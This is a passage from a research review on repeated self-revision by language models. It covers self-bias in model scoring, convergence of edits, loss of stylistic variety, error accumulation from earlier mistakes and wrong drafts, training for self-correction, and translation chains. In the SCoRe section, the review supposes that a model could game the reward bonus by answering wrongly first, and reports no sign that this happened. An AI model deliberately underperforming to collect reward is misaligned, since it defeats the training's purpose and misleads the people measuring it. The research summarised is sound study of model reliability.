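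Higher scores can reflect real improvements. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models revised research papers over several rounds and other models reviewed them. Scores rose, and a manual check of 22 papers found that the revisions had dealt with reviewers' objections. But some papers written by people still had low scores after six rounds, and most of these were about the risks or limitations of a method. Human reviewers had given such papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and a major conference had accepted several. An author who kept revising to satisfy the model reviewers would have been under pressure to write a different kind of paper.

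### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own text. They defined self-bias as an average over many texts:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

An average of zero can hide a lopsided pattern, so they added a second measure, distance skewness. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the differences between the model's scores and the true ones, then

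distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

where both sums run over all pairs, including each difference paired with itself. The result is 0 if overrating and underrating mirror each other, and 1 if the model overrates every text by the same amount. Suppose a model overrates one text by 10 points and underrates ten others by 1 point each. The bias is zero, but the distance skewness is 0.45.

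Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scores 0. It loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. They usually estimated the true score by automatically comparing the translation with a reference translation. All six models they tested scored their own output too high. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations kept rising while the reference-based scores did not improve.

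A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first round of self-refinement and after the tenth, and found no measurable improvement. Measured against the student's assessments, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's grew only from 19.6 to 21.9, but on a 25-point scale it could not have grown much more.

One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it still called the animals rats and said they had become ill. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 and then to a perfect 0.

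An automatic measure of fluency did improve over the rounds. The models seem to have made sentences read more smoothly while often failing to notice that they were wrong. They could often fix an error once something outside the loop had located it. When a separate model that could see the reference translation marked the errors without correcting them, GPT-4's translation included the recovered mice within two revisions.

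Part of the growth in bias comes from the design of the loop, which kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This selection inflates scores even when a judge doesn't favor its own text, as long as its scores contain some random error. Among 11 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations of that error.

Another of the study's experiments, which involved no rewriting, fits this explanation. LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, overrated a single translation by 8.75 points, but it overrated its choice by 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32. Selection can't be the only cause, since the models already overrated their first drafts. It also can't have inflated the essay scores, because Pan and colleagues passed on every rewrite regardless of its score.

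Bias levelled off after the fifth round with the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing with the two smaller ones. Together with the GPT-4 essays, this suggests that stronger models inflate their scores less, although all of these models are now several generations old.

### When GPT-5.5 stops editing

A refinement loop can also run without scores. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. In every round the model received only the title, the latest version and the same instructions. The researchers measured the size of each edit as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

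They used two settings for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely next token. All 50 abstracts reached a fixed point at this setting, meaning that the model returned the text unchanged at least once, and they took 2.6 rounds on average to do so. The average edit shrank from 5.9% of the text in the first round to 0.03% in the tenth. Four abstracts still changed in the tenth round, so they had left their fixed points.

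At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts had an unchanged round at some point, and 28 did not change in the last one. For this setting, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of the edits:

edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t is the number of revisions already made. For the first revision, t = 0 and the curve gives 0.0585 + 0.0070, or about 0.066. It gives 0.030 for the second revision, 0.016 for the third and 0.011 for the fourth. The first term shrinks by about 60% with every round, since e^(−0.923) is about 0.40. The constant second term represents small changes to punctuation or wording that continue at about 0.7% of the text per round.

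This resembles a loop in which each round shrinks deviations to 40% of their previous size, although the curve describes only the size of the edits, not errors. It fits the averages closely, but a curve with three adjustable parameters should fit ten steadily falling averages well.

The text probably settled quickly partly because GPT-5.5 was instructed to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrasing. A text can't settle in this way when the task requires a change. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing tends to alternate between two versions, and they saw the same alternation when they asked for polishing.

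### Why convergence does not show improvement

Convergence shows only that a particular model, with a particular prompt, has stopped making changes. A program that returned every text unchanged would converge immediately, and one that replaced every abstract with the same paragraph would converge after one round, but neither would improve anything. When a model converges, the remaining errors are the ones it fails to detect or leaves uncorrected. GPT-4 gave its translation about the diabetic rats a perfect score, so a loop that stopped when the feedback listed no errors would have stopped there.

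The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Wu and colleagues counted a text as approximately stable once two edits in a row had changed less than 2% of it and its length had stayed nearly the same. Deleting the word "not" from a 200-word abstract changes about 0.5% of the text but can reverse its main finding.

To test whether the abstracts had improved, Wu and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare three versions of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It preferred the tenth version every time:

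| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| After one revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| After ten revisions | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

No person rated the abstracts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that expert readers would provide stronger evidence. The scores are also somewhat doubtful, because conciseness rose by 0.3 points with the first revision, which made the largest edit on average, and by another 0.8 points over the much smaller edits that followed. The contrast between versions may have influenced the judge, a problem Pan and colleagues avoided by showing each annotator only one version.

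Still, GPT-5.5 is far more capable than the models in the 2024 studies, and it was instructed to preserve the content, so the first revision or two plausibly made most of these abstracts easier to read. The perfect scores for technical fidelity are harder to rely on, because only someone who knows the research could check them properly.

Any improvement in quality may come only at the start. For questions with marked answers, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that the benefit of repeated self-revision ran out immediately. The human ratings of GPT-3.5's essays also show that a text can get worse after its best version without the decline showing in the scores from the judge in the loop.

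### What rewriting adds and removes

Most studies of style measure only one rewrite by a model. On the GPT-5.5 curve, the first revision accounts for about 60% of the editing that fades with repeated revision, so one rewrite may show much of what a longer loop would do, at least when the prompt discourages needless changes.

The most detailed recent comparison comes from van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, who had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. The sources included Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. All three models changed all 13 of the chosen features in the same direction. The average changes include these:

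| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also contained more abstract nouns and more phrases such as "looking back", but fewer words like "because". GPT-3.5 had similarly turned an event in the choral essay into a lesson about leadership. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4 changed a teenager's "I'm absolutely broken", written after a break-up, to "I am absolutely broken".

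Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made their changes about a third smaller on average. The instruction worked well against additions, such as extra emotion words, but did much less to protect first-person pronouns and function words, which the models tended to remove.

Rewriting can also change what a text means. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models were given the same drafts and expert comments as the students. On a map of the essays' meaning, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

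In one case, Claude Haiku was told only to correct the student's grammar. The student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicted the conclusion it had kept. It also dropped the "perhaps". In a loop that passes on only the latest version, the model could detect the contradiction in the next round but would have no record of which half kept the student's meaning.

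Rewriting removes some information that cannot be recovered. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had small open models polish messages that people had labeled for qualities such as hostility, then tested how well a trained classifier could still rank them. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, changing 36% of the tokens, the classifier kept only 42% of its ability to rank hostility but nearly all of its ability to recognise the topic. One openly hostile comment looked less hostile after polishing than a mildly dismissive one.

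Chen and Chen then retrained the classifier on polished messages, which removed the distribution shift but recovered only 39% of what had been lost. Unfamiliar text therefore explained only part of the loss. Polishing had also turned different messages into almost the same text, and no later reader could tell them apart. Qwen3-14B edited more lightly, changing about 10% of the tokens, and preserved almost all of the social signals.

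### Do different authors' texts become more alike?

Texts can all change in the same direction without becoming more alike. For example, if a model adds three commas to every essay, the essays still differ from each other as much as before.

Van Nuenen's stories shifted in a common direction and became less varied, but the shift was much larger than the loss of variety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variation between texts in 78% of 58 stylistic features, yet the overall spread of the texts shrank by only 9%. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech and slightly more common in stories that were already formal, which suggests that the models moved texts towards a common style from opposite directions.

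The loss was large enough to hide where a text came from. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone, and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would have succeeded 0.3% of the time. Similarly, in *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), heavy rewriting of blog posts lowered the accuracy of a system that identifies authors by 66.5 percentage points, while a conventional grammar corrector lowered it by only 15.

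Results from larger collections of text are similar. Nature Asia reported in 2026 that when Zhivar Sourati and colleagues asked three older models to rewrite thousands of texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%. The rewrites appeared to keep the original meaning, with similarity scores above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But a sentence that swaps "benefits" and "drawbacks" would probably also score well on such a measure, despite the change in meaning.

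Scientific abstracts provide some evidence against a general loss of variety. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), ChatGPT's polishing gave abstracts by both native and non-native English speakers denser vocabulary and simpler sentences, but the differences between the two groups largely remained. These abstracts already followed strict conventions, so there may have been less individual style to remove. The average difference between the groups can also persist even if writers within each group become more alike.

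Few studies have followed these changes over many rounds. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) followed ten rewrites that alternated between disguising the author's style and imitating it. The text moved further from the original and became more machine-like. Each imitation step restored some of the human style, but later steps restored less. Since half of the prompts asked for a disguise, ordinary polishing might have a weaker effect.

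People can restore some of the variety by editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written drafts to match their own style, and the edited texts varied more than the drafts. But each person's edited text was still closer in style to the other participants' edited texts than to what that person had written alone.

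## Solving problems with one's own mistakes in view

Sums, contest problems and short programs have answer keys, unlike essays and abstracts, so researchers can measure how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later work on them. They can also plant mistakes in the input and see what changes.

### A running total with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and then 7.

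All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of the seven open models, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Some decline is inevitable. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, half of its runs are still free of mistakes after n turns, where

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 14 turns for an accuracy of 95%, 69 for 99% and 693 for 99.9%.

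But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This avoided counting old errors again, so the fall meant that the models were making new errors more often.

As a run gets longer, the input grows and so does the number of mistakes in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

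A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way. After a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in its prompt, which may be why larger models were no less affected. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy on turn 100 after a correct history, but they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

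Mistakes planted in a model's history can lower its accuracy even if the model would not have made them itself. *Pigeonholing* (2026) used random wrong options from multiple-choice questions. Accuracy dropped by 10 to 42% when the history contained one such mistake and by 24 to 62% when it contained five. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even a wrong one.

An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the records in a long ledger. Left alone, the model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

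A single reminder was less reliable. In another of Serval's tests, irrelevant text before each record disrupted the model's count. The model received the correct number once, just after its first mistake, and then kept the count right to the end in only four of 15 runs.

### Hiding the mistakes, or reasoning past them

Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their last total on every turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the models' input limit sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

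Removing old turns worked better. With a sliding window, the input contains only the most recent turns, and Gemma 3 12B did better with smaller windows. A smaller window also shortens the input, so some of the gain may not come from hiding mistakes.

The window works here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. It would fail if the model still needed an instruction from the first turn or a clue from the first chapter. It also can't repair a total that is already wrong, since the last total has to stay in the window.

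Letting the model reason before each answer made a larger difference, but only when the model had been trained to do so. Self-conditioning persisted when Sinha and colleagues merely asked ordinary models to write out their steps. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they reason at length before answering. In this mode, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same no matter how many earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

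Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The second is that the input leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models work on each new turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

The task is artificial, but something similar seems to happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's notes on failed runs by AI agents for cases in which an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because which step in a failed run was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

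### Wrong drafts of hard problems

A model has to read a draft to revise it, whereas it can keep a running total while ignoring most of its old replies. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong drafts affect 11 reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. The eight tasks included contest mathematics, science questions, code and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

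For each task, Cheng and colleagues collected solutions from the three best open models and kept only the problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each tested model then solved the problems either from scratch or with one or two wrong drafts in its prompt. The prompt with drafts also included instructions to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

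The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of contest problems (60 problems in all). The last column is from a separate test in which the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft was wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labeled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 70.7 |
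| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 18.9 |

The loss ranges from about two or three points for the strongest models to 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Several published figures for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because of a copying mistake, so GPT-5's figures are more reliable evidence of how strong models perform.

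Most of these drafts came from other models, so the experiment measures how strongly a plausible wrong solution influences a model, whoever wrote it. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers, right and wrong, for several rounds, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the same model wrote independent solutions, without seeing mistakes from earlier attempts, and took a majority vote, accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions.

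In the Game of 24, the models changed details of a wrong draft but kept much of its failed approach. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch.

The draft was labeled as wrong, so a failure to notice the error can't be the whole explanation. The labels recovered much of the loss for Nemotron-32B and about half for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with them than without them. On a set of general-knowledge questions, five of the six models tested did better with a labeled wrong draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple-choice, so ruling out one option may have helped.

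A wrong draft could still lower a model's accuracy even when the model had correctly declared it wrong. In those cases, Cheng and colleagues found that the two Nemotron models recovered much or all of their accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its usual level. This comparison favours the models, because problems on which they can spot the error are probably easier.

Cheng and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In one, they had the model rewrite the draft or filter out its bad steps before using it, which helped but did not reliably restore the lost accuracy. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half of which included a wrong draft. In that half, the model checks the draft, rejects it and solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft. This raised average accuracy on the contest problems with a wrong draft from about 18% to 27%, still far below the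 51% the model reached with no draft. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

### When another attempt helps

In an ordinary revision loop, many drafts are correct, and correct drafts usually help. The net effect depends on the mix. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a revision, f the chance that the revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

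accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)f is larger than ab, where a is the accuracy of the first answers, f is the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b is the fraction of right answers that it breaks. More accurate first answers leave fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to break. If f and b stayed the same in every round, accuracy would settle at f / (f + b), no matter how accurate the first answers were. In practice the rates change, because the easiest mistakes tend to be fixed first.

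Both rates depend on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. The models could revise their answers for up to five rounds with their earlier answers in view.

Open-ended answers changed often. In the first round or two, many of the changes turned wrong answers into right ones, but in later rounds more of them turned right answers into wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, so few right answers were lost and few wrong ones were corrected. Accuracy on both types changed little after the first or second round.

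Rahmani and colleagues used only two sets of questions, and the models did better with multiple choice on one and with open answers on the other. Their strongest model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. The experiment is better evidence for the pattern of changes than for a current model's accuracy.

### Practising on mistakes the model no longer makes

If models correct themselves badly, developers can try to train them to do it better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first measured how badly Gemini 1.5 Flash did without such training. They gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After its first attempt at each problem, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error, using the same message whether the answer was right or wrong.

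Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%. In the formula, f (the share of wrong answers corrected) is about 10%, and b (the share of right answers made wrong) is 30%. If those rates held, further rounds would bring accuracy down to about 24%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers that the model had written before training, each paired with a correct answer to the same problem. The trained model scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. It changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than it had before training (3.6% of all problems), but corrected only slightly more wrong ones (5.4%). When they added examples in which both answers were right, the second attempt no longer changed the result on any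 problem.

They then measured distribution shift directly. At intervals during training, they tested how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts. One was a fixed set the model had produced before training, and the other was a new set it produced at each test. The model got better at correcting the fixed set, even on problems that were not in the training data, but substantially worse at correcting its own current attempts.

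After training, the model's remaining mistakes were probably different from the ones it had practised on, but not much harder on the whole. If training had fixed the easy mistakes and left the harder ones, first-attempt accuracy should have risen, but it barely changed.

An experiment with programs gave a similar result. After training on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Before training, a second attempt had raised its accuracy by 3 points. Testing only on the other model's programs would have made the training look like a clear success.

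### Two stages and a bonus

DAgger deals with this kind of mismatch by training on the states the current learner reaches. Kumar and colleagues did the same with reinforcement learning. The model writes both attempts during training, and a program compares its answers with the known solution.

This removed the distribution shift but led to another problem, which Kumar and colleagues call "behavior collapse". When they rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them stayed small. The model had learned to give its best answer immediately and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much reward as real correction, so the reward does not favor learning to correct.

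Their method, SCoRe, prevents it in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for the second attempt, and a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't do well by improving the first answer, so it has to get better at correcting.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress between them.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a smaller penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward in the second stage is

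total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, the four possible outcomes earn these rewards:

| First attempt → second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | 2 | 2 |
| wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, correcting a wrong answer gains three points instead of one, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses three instead of one. The bonus also makes a wrong answer followed by a right one worth more than two right answers, so a model could learn to give a wrong answer first. There is no sign that this happened on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

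| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| None, with prompts from Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
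| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. The untrained model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, while the trained model's second attempt raised it by 4.4 points, or 22 of the 500 problems. Most of the improvement therefore comes from eliminating the original loss.

The size of that harm depended heavily on the prompt. With the prompts from Self-Refine, the untrained model lost only 1 point, and SCoRe's improvement over that baseline would be 5.4 points. Reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% without a second attempt. SCoRe's final answers were 2.6 points better, but the model had to write two solutions.

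The result still matters, because earlier attempts to train a model to correct itself without outside feedback had produced almost no gain. SCoRe's gain was larger on programming problems, where accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may be less effective.

### Planted errors in training data

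Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid it with a technique from self-driving cars, where developers artificially shift the camera's position in the training data and teach the car to steer back into its lane.

For text, Wu and colleagues inserted a wrong step into a correct worked solution, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models on those words and the correction but not on the wrong step, so the models would not learn to produce it. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku.

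Wu and colleagues modelled the planted errors on mistakes they had seen such models make. For multiplication, they found that between 95% and 99% of a model's natural wrong steps, depending on the model, exactly matched one of 10,000 planted ones. The method still did not work, which suggests that covering the right kinds of error is not enough.

The trained models handled planted errors well but did badly on natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 detected 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The best result on natural errors came from Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which detected 78% of them but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. When a model detected an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated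 the same wrong step.

Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma 3.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the contexts in which errors occur. A planted error lands at a random step, often one the model would have gotten right, so it clashes with what the model would have written. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so the model is likely to get the same wrong result when it redoes the calculation. The training data covered nearly all the wrong steps, but not in the contexts where the model would make them.

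Planted errors worked very well in a different setting. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) put them into pretraining, the first and longest part of a model's training. They trained models from scratch on school-style word problems, written by a program, in which some quantities have to be calculated before others. At each planted error, the solution starts to define a quantity that the model can't calculate yet. A special marker then cancels that step, and the correct one follows.

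On problems harder than any in the training data, accuracy rose from 78% to about 94% when the training solutions had a 50% chance of a planted error before each step. The amount of training text was the same, so these models saw fewer problems. Ye and colleagues found it unnecessary to exclude the wrong steps from training. Models trained with a 20% chance of an error cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, so they had not simply learned to make mistakes.

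Ye and colleagues also separated noticing an error from correcting it. Models trained only on correct solutions already contained most of the information needed to notice an error. A small addition to the model could detect from its internal state, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. But when they used this to make the model go back and try again, its accuracy on the problems rose only from 78% to 80%, and larger gains required corrections in the training data.

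They also had to come during pretraining or in large amounts. Fine-tuning a finished model on the same data gave no significant improvement if it adjusted only a small set of added weights. Adjusting all the weights worked, but took about as much training as the original pretraining.

This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues failed, since they started from finished models and trained them fairly briefly. The type of error may matter too. Ye and colleagues made the arithmetic almost trivial, and the error they planted was the one their models made most often. A model can recognize that error by checking which quantities it has already calculated, whereas to find an error in multiplication it has to repeat the calculation it got wrong. Sudoku fits this explanation less well, because a bad move is easy to check and the models still missed most of their natural errors.

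Other evidence suggests that training text works better when it resembles the model's own writing. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on model-written reasoning that ended in wrong answers could improve it more than fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by people. In another experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on model-written solutions, a quarter of which were completely flawed. It did about as well as when trained on human-written solutions, and 5 points worse than when trained on model-written solutions with no added flaws.

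### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models now get much of their training from reinforcement learning on their own solutions, mistakes included. This trains them on the errors they currently make, as SCoRe required, and teaches them to notice and revise some of those errors in the middle of an answer. Older results therefore exaggerate the problem for current models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, had not been trained this way when it lost 11 points on its second attempt.

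Reasoning alone does not make a model robust, though. All 11 models tested in *Contextual Drag* were reasoning models, and the open ones typically lost 10 to 20 points. GPT-5 lost about three, and newer models may well lose less.

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes, while Cheng and colleagues found that much of it remained. The difference probably lies in the tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' task, a model can work out the next total without consulting its old replies, but Cheng and colleagues told their models to study the incorrect draft. Their problems were also much harder, so a model that rejected the draft often couldn't reliably solve the problem itself.

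As a model reasons through a problem, its earlier steps become part of its input. *FoE* (2026) examines chains of reasoning in which a model solves the same problem several times, and finds that the first solution tends to be the best. A wrong step stays in the input and leads to further wrong steps, so continuing to reason can add errors. Correcting the original mistake prevented many of the later ones, but correcting only a later mistake usually did not help because the original could still cause more.

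## Passing a text along: translation chains, retelling and delegated editing

Some tasks should preserve a text's content, such as translating it without changing the meaning or reorganizing a file without losing entries. For these tasks, researchers can check the output against the original text, even if it is ordinary prose. They can have a model with fixed weights repeat the task dozens of times and compare every version with the original. If a chain of translations turns a lorry into a bus, that is plainly an error. Polishing an abstract is harder to judge, because the model may eventually stop making changes, but that doesn't show whether the abstract got better.

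### The lorry that became a bus

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip after the first started from the English text that the previous one had produced, and the model never saw the original again. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three sources: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024.

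One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B translated it through Thai:

| Round trips | What the English text reports |
|---|---|
| 2 | A lorry driver gets a fine after a stone slab falls off and damages a passing car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes loose from it and forces passing cars off the road |
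| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it, with an explosion on the road |
| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it, with an explosion on the road |

The number 50,000 remains through all 100 round trips, but its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Some errors also depend on earlier ones. For example, compensation makes sense only after the text has changed from the rock falling off the bus to the rock hitting it. Each version is readable, so a model that receives only the tenth has no evidence that the bus may be an error.

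To measure the damage, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each version into single claims and check them against the original. This mainly tests whether the claims in the new text are true, and is much less sensitive to omissions. The table gives the average rate at which the score fell on the news articles:

| Model | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
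| Llama | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Mistral | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.038 |

The rates are useful only for comparison because their unit is unclear. They can't be losses per round trip, since a loss of 0.038 per trip would reduce a perfect score of 1 to zero in fewer than 30 of the 100 trips. With both models, accuracy fell four to six times as fast through Thai as through French.

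Mohamed and colleagues suggest that some languages do less harm because they are similar to English and because the models had seen more of them in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The alphabet alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Mistral did slightly worse with Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, than with Chinese.

Longer routes were worse. In one test, each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with a randomly chosen model at every step. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, about 5% of the claims still agreed with the original. A route through only French and Thai left about 6%, so the two extra languages did little further damage.

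Temperature made a large difference when Mohamed and colleagues tested it with Llama on 30 of the news articles, using French. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling. Stricter prompts also helped. The bare instruction to translate preserved the least, and a prompt that also forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved the most.

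Mohamed and colleagues' low-temperature result suggests that the loss can be small and can stop early, at least through French, although they call distortion unavoidable. They did not test low temperature with Thai. The lorry example illustrates well how errors develop, but all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is not a guide to how well a current model translates Thai.

### Why a chain without randomness settles

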